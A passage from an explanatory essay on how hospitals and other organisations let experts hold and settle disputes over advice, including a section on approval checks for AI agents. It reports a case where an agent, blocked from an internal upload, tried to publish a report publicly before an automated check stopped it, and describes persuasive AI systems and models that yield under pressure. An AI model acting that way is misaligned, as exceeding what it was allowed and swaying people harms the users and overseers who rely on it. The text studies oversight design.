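| Only 5.7% of objections are right | The hold never pays |
| The reviewer upholds 60% of right objections and 30% of wrong ones | The hold never pays |

In the last three rows, even an instant review would do more harm than good, so the organisation would need a better reviewer or better objections.

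The harm from delay, *c*, is an average across patients. Waiting does most of its harm when the advice was good, and may do none when it was bad. Suppose a delay does 15 units of harm to a patient who needs the treatment and none to one who doesn't. If the probability that the patient needs it is 0.76, *c* is 0.76 × 15 = 11.4, and the hold is still slightly better than acting at once.

The formula also compares a hold with no review at all, so it overstates the benefit of the hold when staff could start the action and review it at the same time. For example, a nurse can start a drip and close it if the reviewer upholds the objection. Suppose that only 30 of the 100 units of harm occur before a ruling, and that a mistaken ruling would do the same damage either way. The hold then saves 0.24 × 0.8 × 30 = 5.76 units, so it is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than that. But a review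 that finishes after an amputation cannot prevent any of the harm.

If the expert is right more often than not, the organisation could also just do what she says. When 60 per cent of objections are right and the other figures stay the same, the formula allows a delay that adds a loss of up to 44 units. But following the expert at once loses only 40 units on average, while a hold loses 16 plus the loss from the delay. A hold is therefore the best of the three options only if the delay adds less than 24.

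The organisation can use the same quantities to decide what happens if a hold expires without a ruling. Following the advice has an expected loss of *pL*, or 24 units in the original example, and cancelling the action has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*M*, or 76. For the same *p*, the action should go ahead unless bad advice does more than about 3.2 times as much damage as a wrongful cancellation. The organisation should choose the default and the time limit before any dispute begins, because a reviewer who always believes the answer is ten minutes away could keep extending the hold until the patient has waited an hour.

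No hospital knows these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which ones to estimate. It also shows that "stop whenever anyone is worried" can be a bad rule even if worried people are often right.

### What happened when software blocked an order

In the trial mentioned earlier, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) at the University of Pennsylvania tested software that blocked orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely. Because the software held the clinician's order rather than its own advice, the trial is better evidence about the drawbacks of holds than about the accuracy of experts.

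The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it by a deliberately inconvenient method. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, they could either record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia or phone the pharmacist.

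The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the stop (57.2 per cent) and 20 of 148 with the phone call (13.5 per cent). The university's ethics board at first hesitated to approve the trial because the stop seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

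The delays that ended the trial after about six months affected four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days, and that Strom said the prescribers had probably become distracted and never called the pharmacist. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed. But David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought that going without the antibiotic was more dangerous for those patients than taking both drugs.

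Four delays among 194 alerts is about 2 per cent. The main result cannot show whether the stop was worth those delays, because it measures orders, not bleeds. It also counts an abandoned order as a success, whether the prescriber reconsidered or forgot to phone. A hospital that used the same measure for its experts' holds would make the same mistake, since an action may never resume because the objection succeeded or because the case got lost.

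Judged by the five choices, this hold had three weaknesses. Blocked orders had no time limit to bring them back to anyone's attention, lifting a block depended on a busy prescriber remembering a phone call, and the written exception covered only one reason for giving the antibiotic. The two hospitals later went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber, so the person responsible for following up knows that the order is in dispute. About 300 patients a year at those hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

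Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles about hard stops. Four of the studies compared a hard stop with a soft one, and the hard stop worked better in three of them, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. In the fourth, which concerned reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds worked better than no alert. But none of the studies compared how often the two kinds led to harm. Similarly, 58 of the 69 studies of prescribing software in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* did not report what happened to patients.

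Staff also find ways around a block. In one study that Powers and colleagues reviewed, a hard stop required clinicians to document the purpose of chemotherapy in a note. Documentation did not increase, and some clinicians said they had stopped using the note template. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. False values are worse than a bypassed stop because they remain in the chart, where the software may base later advice on them.

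Staff accepted hard stops more readily when the hospital had involved them in the design, revised the stops several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to the stops being rare. When an organisation lets experts hold an action, the staff whose work is delayed will probably react in much the same way.

### Work that can stop safely

Car assembly can be paused while workers look into a problem. At Toyota's plants, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the line, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the workstation. If they solve the problem by then, the leader cancels the call and the line never stops. Otherwise, that stretch of the line stops.

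The worker can thus ask for help without diagnosing the problem, and gets it before the line stops. If the team leader doesn't arrive, the line stops by itself, which is safe. The system works because a stopped line costs money but doesn't damage the car. The cost of delay, *c*, is small compared with the cost of finding the fault in a finished vehicle, and the team leader usually only needs to look.

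American rules adopted in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, require offshore oil and gas operators to give everyone on a facility stop-work authority. Anyone who sees an imminent danger to people or the environment may stop the work or decline a task, and those who are told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops safely and in an orderly way. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger doesn't exist or has passed, and the operator must document that decision.

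This covers most of the five choices. Anyone may place the hold, it applies to the dangerous work, and a named authority lifts it. The hold has no expiry date, which suits a danger that may last for days. The drilling crew must stop in an orderly way because oil or gas may enter the well if the crew stops pumping at the wrong moment. Someone therefore has to know how to bring the work to its resting state.

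### Patients and aircraft that cannot wait

Waiting is not safe for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. Hart's patient could have got worse while people argued, but the dopamine, or the slow drip in the other version of the story, made the wait less dangerous. In such cases, staff can sometimes make it safe to wait for a while by treating the most urgent problem in a way that leaves the disputed question open. A hospital could include these interim measures in its protocol so that a nurse who objects can propose something other than delay.

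Another option is to make the check so quick that nobody has to suspend the action. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical providers a limited time to decide whether each of 12 simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When a simulated AI system summarised the patient's information and added a recommendation, the providers made more correct decisions than they did without help, and were no slower, although the recommendations were sometimes wrong. Many had already formed an opinion by the time the recommendation appeared at the end, so they could use it to check themselves. However, the experiment was online, and the providers had no patient to treat or team to direct.

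Mastrianni and colleagues warn that techniques that force people to think again generally slow them down. They cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The participants weren't experts, but the result complicates the case for always asking for the expert's plan first. In an emergency, the seconds this takes are part of *c*.

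Pilots sometimes have no time for any review. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the cargo plane's system issued a command to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the command to climb, but his commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

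The copilot was right and objected in time, but the crew had little more than half a minute, and the planes kept closing on each other while they talked. The controller couldn't have settled the dispute either, because he didn't know what advice the two crews had received from their systems.

Collision-avoidance systems coordinate their commands by radio, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A crew that follows the controller instead can undo this coordination and endanger both aircraft, even if the controller's instruction was sensible by itself. The German investigators found that the international guidance in force at the time was incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, then made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's command even if it conflicts with a controller's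 instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

So the rule puts the human's instruction on hold, not the system's. One accident can't show that the software is generally more accurate than controllers. The stronger argument for the rule is that someone had to settle the priority beforehand, and that a command coordinated between two aircraft works only if both crews follow it. Neither reason applies to Hart's patient, because her nurse and physician had minutes to talk and no other patient's safety depended on her receiving the fluids.

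### Holds on AI agents

Hart's refusal worked because the software couldn't start a drip. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act, may make a recommendation and carry it out within seconds, so an expert who disagrees can't stop it by declining to take part. Instead, the software that executes the agent's commands has to block the action until someone releases it. A message asking the agent to wait is weaker, because it relies on the agent to comply.

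The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It used to ask the user to approve each action by default. In August 2026 the company replaced this default for most individual and team subscribers with an automated check, called auto mode, that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 per cent of the approval requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

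An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

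These are the company's own figures, published to defend its new default, and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, the decline within sessions is a serious problem for any rule that requires approval for everything. In the formula, every unnecessary hold lowers *r* for the next one. Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6 per cent.

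Many users had already turned off the hold themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so a company may believe that its staff approve every action when nobody does.

Other users let the agent act unless they object, and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions' experience approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

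Many of the interruptions weren't objections. By Claude's classification, users stopped it to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Some stopped it because they had all the help they needed. The interruption rate therefore overstates how often people disagreed with the agent. It also doesn't show how many interruptions came before any damage was done. Half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly may return to a finished job.

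Interrupting is good enough for an action that the user can undo. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8 per cent of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, an organisation that required approval only for irreversible actions would ask people to approve one action in 125, which might be few enough for them to read each request. But the study assessed each action separately, so the estimate doesn't account for a series of reversible steps that add up to something nobody can easily undo.

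The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests holding plans for review as well, although some users who rejected a plan probably just wanted changes. Reviewing a plan gives the expert one large decision instead of many small ones, but an agent may depart from its plan when something fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. Someone who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would not have foreseen the attempt to publish it.

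The example also shows why the second of the five choices is harder for agents. A nurse told not to start a drip is unlikely to look for another way to deliver the fluid. When the automated check blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. A hold on a single command can fail if the agent gets the same result another way, so the hold should cover the result the expert objects to, such as making the report public, and every tool that could produce it.

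Agents can also suspend their own actions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An expert's objection would be most valuable when an agent is confidently wrong, but an agent in that state has no reason to ask.

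An automated check doesn't replace the expert either. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. If a hospital agent with a similar check ordered the standard dose of fluids for a woman with low blood pressure, the check would probably let the order through because it was routine and authorised. A nurse who had seen the woman's dialysis catheter would need a way to block that one order at the pump, and a physician to call while it was blocked.

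## Arguing the objection and deciding who is right

Hart's dispute with the charge nurse ended because a physician overheard it and made the decision. Otherwise, the two nurses would have had to settle it themselves, with no agreed way to do so. A hold only gives somebody time to decide, so it doesn't provide a way to settle the dispute.

The decision could rest with the system, the expert, or another person who has considered both the advice and the objection. Philosophers of medicine have defended all three options, mostly when discussing doctors and diagnostic software.

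### Deferring to the system

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests the three answers on an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give no drugs and watch the patient closely. The evidence on treating such clots is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

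The argument for deferring, which Pozzi and colleagues find in its strongest form in the work of Bjerring and Busch, runs roughly as follows:

1. The system can take in far more of the relevant evidence than a clinician can, and its judgments are more reliable.
2. Anyone who knows that a source is more reliable than she is should bring her own judgment into line with it.
3. Dr. Parker should therefore accept that the full dose is the better treatment.

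Bjerring and Busch worry that a doctor who reasons this way may neglect what the patient wants. Grote and Berens defend a milder version of this reasoning. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with equal confidence. They think deferring to the algorithm would be reasonable, since it has probably learned from several experts' opinions.

Pozzi and colleagues object to the first premise, arguing that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs. That may be true, but the objection gets weaker as systems improve. A more lasting problem is that the second premise holds only if the clinician has no relevant evidence that the system lacks. Dr. Parker has such evidence, because she can see that the patient is stable and the patient has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants.

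Dr. Parker may also have a simpler objection. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with people who were stable and "otherwise healthy", but the patient they describe has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER does make that comparison, she could accept that it is generally more reliable than she is and still reject its advice here.

Bjerring and Busch allow that a clinician's know-how may sometimes excuse her from following a superior system, but she has to justify not following it. In practice, this is close to a comply-or-explain rule.

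### Letting the clinician overrule it

The case for giving the clinician the last word depends on responsibility more than accuracy:

1. The clinician has to answer for what happens to the patient.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for a decision that they had no power to change.
3. The clinician must therefore be able to reject the system's advice.

Laws and professional guidelines often call for a human to be able to overrule the system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have published similar recommendations.

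Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules don't specify when the clinician should use this power. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice every time. They cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, where five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They also admit that comparable cases involving medical AI are largely undocumented.

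Their other complaint, that overruling is all or nothing, seems unfair. After seeing PE-TER's advice, Dr. Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues say the overruling approach leaves out this option, but a doctor who may reject the full dose can presumably prescribe a short course instead. The argument from responsibility shows that she needs the power to depart from the advice, but it doesn't help her decide whether to do so.

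### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose what they call the rule of disagreement. If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge, another physician must give a second opinion. If the system agrees, nobody has to do anything further. Their reasoning is:

1. A physician who disagrees with an equally qualified colleague has to justify her final decision.
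2. With a human colleague she can do this, because each can give reasons and challenge the other's.
3. A diagnostic system neither gives reasons in this sense nor responds to them. It finds correlations in data, and the tools that explain its output leave the physician to interpret them.
4. The system's disagreement therefore puts a burden of proof on the physician that she can't discharge by arguing with the system.
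5. Another physician can exchange reasons with her and share the responsibility, so she should consult one.

Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They think the physician in charge should not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

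Language models have made the third premise harder to defend, since they can now generate reasons, even if unreliable ones, and replies to objections. The point about responsibility is less affected, because a patient's family or a disciplinary board can't hold a fluent model accountable any more than they can a score.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the other half of the rule. They argue that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If so, the rule should require a second physician in every case, and the software would slow diagnosis down instead of speeding it up.

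They are right that agreement isn't proof, but their conclusion doesn't follow if physicians' time is limited. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, an organisation finds an error in about one of every four cases where the expert objected and about one in 44 where she didn't. It therefore makes sense to send every disputed case to a second physician and only a sample of the others.

The rule also has practical gaps. A physician might look at the system's diagnosis first and fit her own to it, so that no disagreement appears. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge this and suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, much as a critiquing system does. They also accept that the rule is no use where there is no second doctor. They think the need for any diagnosis at all outweighs worries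 about who is responsible in such places.

More seriously for someone in Hart's position, the rule applies only when the software contradicts the physician in charge. If the physician and the software agree, the case counts as settled even if the nurse disagrees.

### Sorting disagreements by their cause

Pozzi and colleagues think that all three answers make the same mistakes. Each assumes that somebody has to resolve the disagreement, that it should be settled by whoever has more authority on the question, that agreement is unproblematic, and that the clinician and the system are opponents. Their own argument is roughly this:

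1. Clinicians and systems disagree for different reasons. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or put different values on the possible outcomes.
2. Both may be wrong, or each may be partly right.
3. The best response depends on why they disagree.
4. A standard protocol for every disagreement is therefore a bad idea.

The responses they list include looking for more evidence, repeating a test, adjusting a dose, changing the treatment and referring the patient to a different specialist. A doctor and a system might disagree even when both are trying to avoid risk. PE-TER recommends the full dose to prevent another clot, while Dr. Parker avoids it to prevent a bleed. Asking the patient which risk worries them more might settle that dispute, but better data on the scan would not.

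This is the most useful of the four positions for someone who has to look into an objection, because it starts with what the two sides disagree about. Hart's disagreement with the alert was mostly about evidence. He had seen a catheter that the alert apparently didn't take into account, so the adjudicator would next look at the patient and find out how much fluid she could tolerate.

But the conclusion against a standard protocol goes too far. Even monitoring a patient with a clot instead of giving her a drug is a decision. If the two sides still disagree when time runs out, someone has to choose, and it is better to know in advance who. An organisation could easily adopt a protocol that names this person and requires staff to identify the cause of the disagreement, without deciding beforehand which side wins.

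Pozzi and colleagues also criticise the second-opinion approach because waiting for another physician could harm a patient with a clot. Their own suggestions, repeating a test or suspending the treatment, have the same problem because they also take time. A compromise is not always safer than either original plan, since a short course of anticoagulants could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding and still fail to prevent another clot.

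### Arguing with a language model

The quickest way to test an objection might be to raise it with the system. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a language-model assistant built for this. The person and the AI each state a view, and the assistant identifies where they differ. The person and the AI then discuss the individual features of the case on which they disagree. Either can change position before the person makes the final decision.

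An exploratory study of graduate admissions decisions suggested that the assistant could make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the AI when they should. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the assistant would help a specialist arguing over a sick patient. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) points out that most studies of this kind have used simple or generic tasks.

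That paper also describes other roles for a language model. One team used a model as a devil's advocate that argued against the AI's recommendation or against the majority in a group. Another used a model to find evidence in the biomedical literature for and against an AI's suggestion. The paper itself proposes a model that builds on the person's own reasoning instead of presenting a rival view. All of these could help an expert prepare an objection without the model having to decide whether she is right.

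Language models are poorly suited to that job, partly because they tend to give way. Fanous and colleagues reported in 2025 that three models, when challenged, changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions in about 58 per cent of cases. The models went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44 per cent of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may give way less often. Even when a model corrects a wrong answer under pressure, it has not necessarily worked out why the answer was wrong.

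A model's concession is evidence for an objection only if the model concedes more often to right objections than to wrong ones. Suppose that 24 per cent of objections are right, and that the model concedes to 90 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. When it concedes, the chance that the objection is right rises only from 24 to about 26 per cent. The organisation therefore learns almost nothing from the concession, although the expert will probably feel vindicated.

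### When the system is the better debater

A model that defends its advice against an objection may be too persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. In written conversations, they shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

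The debaters and the AI in this experiment argued about the same issues, but the AI changed people's minds more. This shows that success in an argument can depend on skill as well as on the merits, so a specialist who loses an argument to such a system may have been wrong, or may just have been worse at arguing. The conversations were about policy, however, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could talk a nurse out of what she has seen at the bedside.

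Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, deliberately built a system that argues. Ardent, as they call it, works like this:

1. A case arrives, and the person states what they intend to do.
2. The decision-support model proposes an action, which may be different.
3. Ardent shows explanations of the model's proposal, one at a time, for as long as the person wants more.
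4. The person makes the final decision.
5. Ardent uses that decision to update its estimate of which explanations are convincing.

Chan and colleagues restricted Ardent to established methods of explaining a model's output, to make manipulation less likely. They hoped these explanations would persuade people when the model was right and show them when it was wrong. They report that Ardent outperformed competing systems in simulations and in a study where people classified images.

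But Ardent's objective is to maximise how often people take the proposed action. It learns from what they finally do, with no data on whether they were right. If an explanation exposes the model's mistake and the person sensibly rejects the advice, that explanation counts as a failure and Ardent becomes less likely to show it again.

Chan and colleagues' own model of how people reason can be used to show why this matters. In a simplified form, a person who sees explanation *e* updates her belief that action *a* is best as follows:

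new belief in *a* ∝ old belief in *a* × *q*(*e*, *a*)

Here *q*(*e*, *a*) is the probability she gives to seeing explanation *e* if *a* were best. Suppose Hart is 70 per cent sure that giving the fluids is wrong. The software then shows him an explanation that he thinks is three times as likely to appear if the fluids are right as if they are wrong. His odds against the fluids fall from 7:3 to 7:9, so his confidence that the fluids are wrong drops to about 44 per cent.

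That would be reasonable if the software had picked the explanation without regard to its effect on him. But if it searches for the explanation most likely to convince him, it may find a convincing one whether or not the fluids are right. A convincing explanation is then very weak evidence that they are, so the ratio should be close to one and he should remain about 70 per cent sure.

An organisation could easily overlook the damage done when experts drop correct objections. Suppose experts have 125 objections, of which 30 are right, and the system's arguments lead them to drop 21 of the right ones and 76 of the wrong ones. Of the 28 objections left, 9 are right. The experts now appear more accurate, because the share of their objections that are right has risen from 24 to 32 per cent, but 21 errors they had caught will go ahead.

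The expert should record the objection before discussing it with the system, and the record should remain even if the expert withdraws the objection. The system can supply references, calculate a dose or list the factors it used, but a person who can check those answers should decide who is right.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening has a long-established way of settling disagreements between experts. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Kempt and Nagel give Germany's programme as an example of a second opinion that neither the patient nor the doctor has to request. When the two readers disagree, a third radiologist or a small panel usually decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The arbitrators can look at the images again and compare them with her earlier mammograms, and they often know what each reader thought.

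If a programme uses AI as one of the readers, the same procedure can settle disagreements between the AI and a radiologist. Often the software flags a problem where the radiologist sees none, which is the reverse of Hart's case.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of more than 55,000 women. Radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. They called back a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI alone than of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Yet among the women called back, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI alone than in those flagged by one radiologist alone.

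The comparison doesn't prove that the panel was unfairly sceptical of the software, although it may have been. The panel's strictness alone could have produced the difference. If it called back only the women with the most suspicious AI findings, a high proportion of them would have cancer even if nearly all the findings it dismissed were harmless.

To find out whether the dismissals were mistakes, researchers have to follow the women who were not called back. Some will develop symptoms before their next appointment, and others will have cancer found at their next mammogram. Researchers then have to check whether the tumour is where the software placed its mark, because a cancer in the other breast may be unrelated to the original finding. This can take years, so a screening programme needs to keep the AI's marks for the women it does not call back if it is to judge its arbitrators.

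Hospitals could follow up dismissed objections from staff in the same way, but only if the record shows what each objection was.

### Choosing who gives the second opinion

A second opinion is less useful if the organisation always asks someone who tends to agree with the system. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose using software to find an expert who is likely to disagree with the system. They tested two methods on quality assessments of cervical images. Six physicians had independently rated each of 98 cases, and they were not unanimous in 66 per cent of them.

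The simpler method trains a separate model of each physician. If the AI tool predicts that an image is good, the software picks the physician whose model gives the lowest probability that they will agree.

The other method uses only one model, which has learned from all the physicians together. For each physician, it asks how the model's prediction would change if that person's past ratings had counted slightly more. In symbols, if *P* is the predicted probability and a physician's ratings receive a weight of 1 + *ε*, that physician's influence is the rate at which *P* changes as *ε* rises from zero:

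influence = d*P* / d*ε*, at *ε* = 0

The software recommends the physician whose influence most lowers the probability when the AI tool predicts yes, or most raises it when the tool predicts no. If no physician's influence moves the prediction the other way, the software can recommend no one, so the method also gives some indication of when a second opinion is worth requesting.

When the physicians were split, this method found someone who disagreed with the AI 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the separate models. The gap was larger when the AI's answer was no (69 against 50 per cent). The method also spread requests more evenly, which matters if every dispute would otherwise go to the same busy person.

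De-Arteaga and colleagues measured only whether the chosen physician disagreed, and they leave the question of whether decisions improve to later research. Using the method to choose an adjudicator is also risky. If one expert has objected to the advice and the organisation picks a second because she is likely to reject it too, the outcome is nearly decided before she reviews the case.

The physician who most strongly disagrees with the AI's prediction would be better as an advocate than as the judge. The calculation that identifies her can also identify the physician who most strongly supports the prediction. An organisation could ask both for their reasons and let someone else decide. This would take three people's time, so it probably suits a dispute over cancer treatment better than one over an IV drip.

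### Using a second system to call in a human

Disagreement between AI systems can also alert an organisation to cases that no expert has questioned. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) pairs one AI system with another trained separately on the same task. A human reviews any case where their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The two systems don't exchange arguments, despite the paper's title.

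In one test, two programs identified the main object in each of 50,000 photographs, and their top answers differed for 23.3 per cent of the photographs. The main program was wrong 25.2 per cent of the time. If a human corrected every disputed photograph, the error rate would fall to 10.7 per cent. Sending the human the same number of randomly chosen photographs would reduce it only to 19.3 per cent.

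Fridman and colleagues assumed that the human was always right. If the human makes mistakes, their judgement may not improve the results. The main program was wrong on 62.4 per cent of the disputed photographs, so a human who was wrong on half of them would still help. On an easier version of the task, where the program only had to include the right answer among its five best guesses, it was wrong on 22.2 per cent of the disputed photographs, so a human who was wrong on a quarter of them would make the results worse.

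The remaining 10.7 per cent are photographs on which both programs gave the same wrong answer. No human would look at those, so the design has the weakness Woods saw in redundant checks. In a hospital, two systems agreeing could also make staff more confident in the wrong treatment.

Fridman and colleagues also compared Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with a neural network they had trained to steer. They used the difference between the two to predict handovers, in which Autopilot returns control to the driver or the driver takes it, and were right 90.4 per cent of the time. However, they tested this on equal numbers of moments with and without a handover. Their data contain 6,500 handovers in 420 hours of driving, so the six-second periods they counted as handovers make up only about 2.6 per cent of the time. If the method missed 9.6 per cent of handovers and gave false warnings at 9.6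 per cent of other moments, only about one warning in five would be correct in ordinary driving.

A false warning is a minor inconvenience to an alert driver, but a hospital that called a physician five times for every real problem would repeatedly interrupt the physician's care of other patients. The hospital could raise the threshold for disagreement, but it would then miss more errors.

### Formal dissent at NASA

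NASA, the American space agency, lets members of a team dissent formally from a decision before it takes effect. A member can agree, disagree but support the decision anyway, or disagree and ask managers at a higher level to review it. The last option is for disagreements that the person considers important enough to need such a review. When there is time, the procedure is as follows:

1. The two sides write a joint account of the issue. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely consequences, and what each recommends.
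2. A representative of each side approves the account, so neither can misstate the other's case.
3. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
4. Management decides, and gives its decision to the dissenter in writing. The decision becomes part of the project's record.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upward, as far as the head of the agency.

In urgent cases, the two sides can present the same information orally and write it up afterwards.

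The joint account is the most useful part of this procedure because people who have to agree on the facts soon find out whether they disagree about anything else. Hart and the charge nurse could have agreed within a minute that the woman had low blood pressure and a dialysis catheter, and that the protocol called for fluids. A physician could then have decided the remaining question, how much fluid she could safely have.

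The facts were not the main problem in a 2006 dispute over a space shuttle launch. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching *Discovery* because insulating foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, decided to launch. The two men left their objections on the record but did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely.

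The flight would most likely have gone well even if the chance of serious damage had been one in 50, so the safe return doesn't show that the objectors were wrong. The dispute was largely about how much risk to accept, and Griffin had the authority to accept it for the agency. An adjudicator needs that authority to settle a dispute over values, because being better informed is enough only to settle a dispute over facts.

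### Non-concurrence at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for staff who disagree with a document that is still awaiting signature. At the commission, employees who work on a document often have to record their agreement, or concurrence, before a manager signs it. An employee who can't agree may file a non-concurrence:

1. The employee first tries to resolve the concern informally with colleagues and managers.
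2. If that fails, the employee fills in a form that explains the objection and can propose an alternative.
3. The managers responsible for the document discuss the concern with the employee and write a response, which may include changes to the document.
4. The official who is due to sign considers the objection and the response before deciding whether to go ahead.
5. The form stays with the record of the decision, and the employee can ask the commission to make it public.

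An employee who still disagrees after the document is issued can use a separate procedure for differing professional opinions. A panel then reviews the position the agency has adopted, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the panel's seats.

The two agencies differ in who decides. At NASA, the dispute goes to a higher level of management. In a non-concurrence, the official who was going to sign the document still decides, and independent review comes only afterwards. This is quicker, and that official may well know the document best, but may also have a deadline to meet or have approved the approach months ago. A later review can still correct a policy on reactor safety, but it would be too late for Hart's patient, who would already have received the fluids.

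### Setting the rules for a decision

An adjudicator has to know how strong an objection must be to succeed. With *L* as the loss from acting on bad advice and *M* the loss from rejecting good advice, as before, upholding the objection is the better choice if the chance *p* that it is right satisfies:

*p* > *M* / (*L* + *M*)

If rejecting good advice is as harmful as acting on bad advice, an objection should succeed only when it is more likely right than wrong. If acting on bad advice is four times as harmful, a 20 per cent chance that the objection is right is enough. So it makes little sense to put the burden of proof always on the expert or always on the system, as the arguments for deferring and overruling tend to do. A hospital could set a low bar for objections to an irreversible operation and a much higher one for objections to an urgent treatment that staff can stop at any time.

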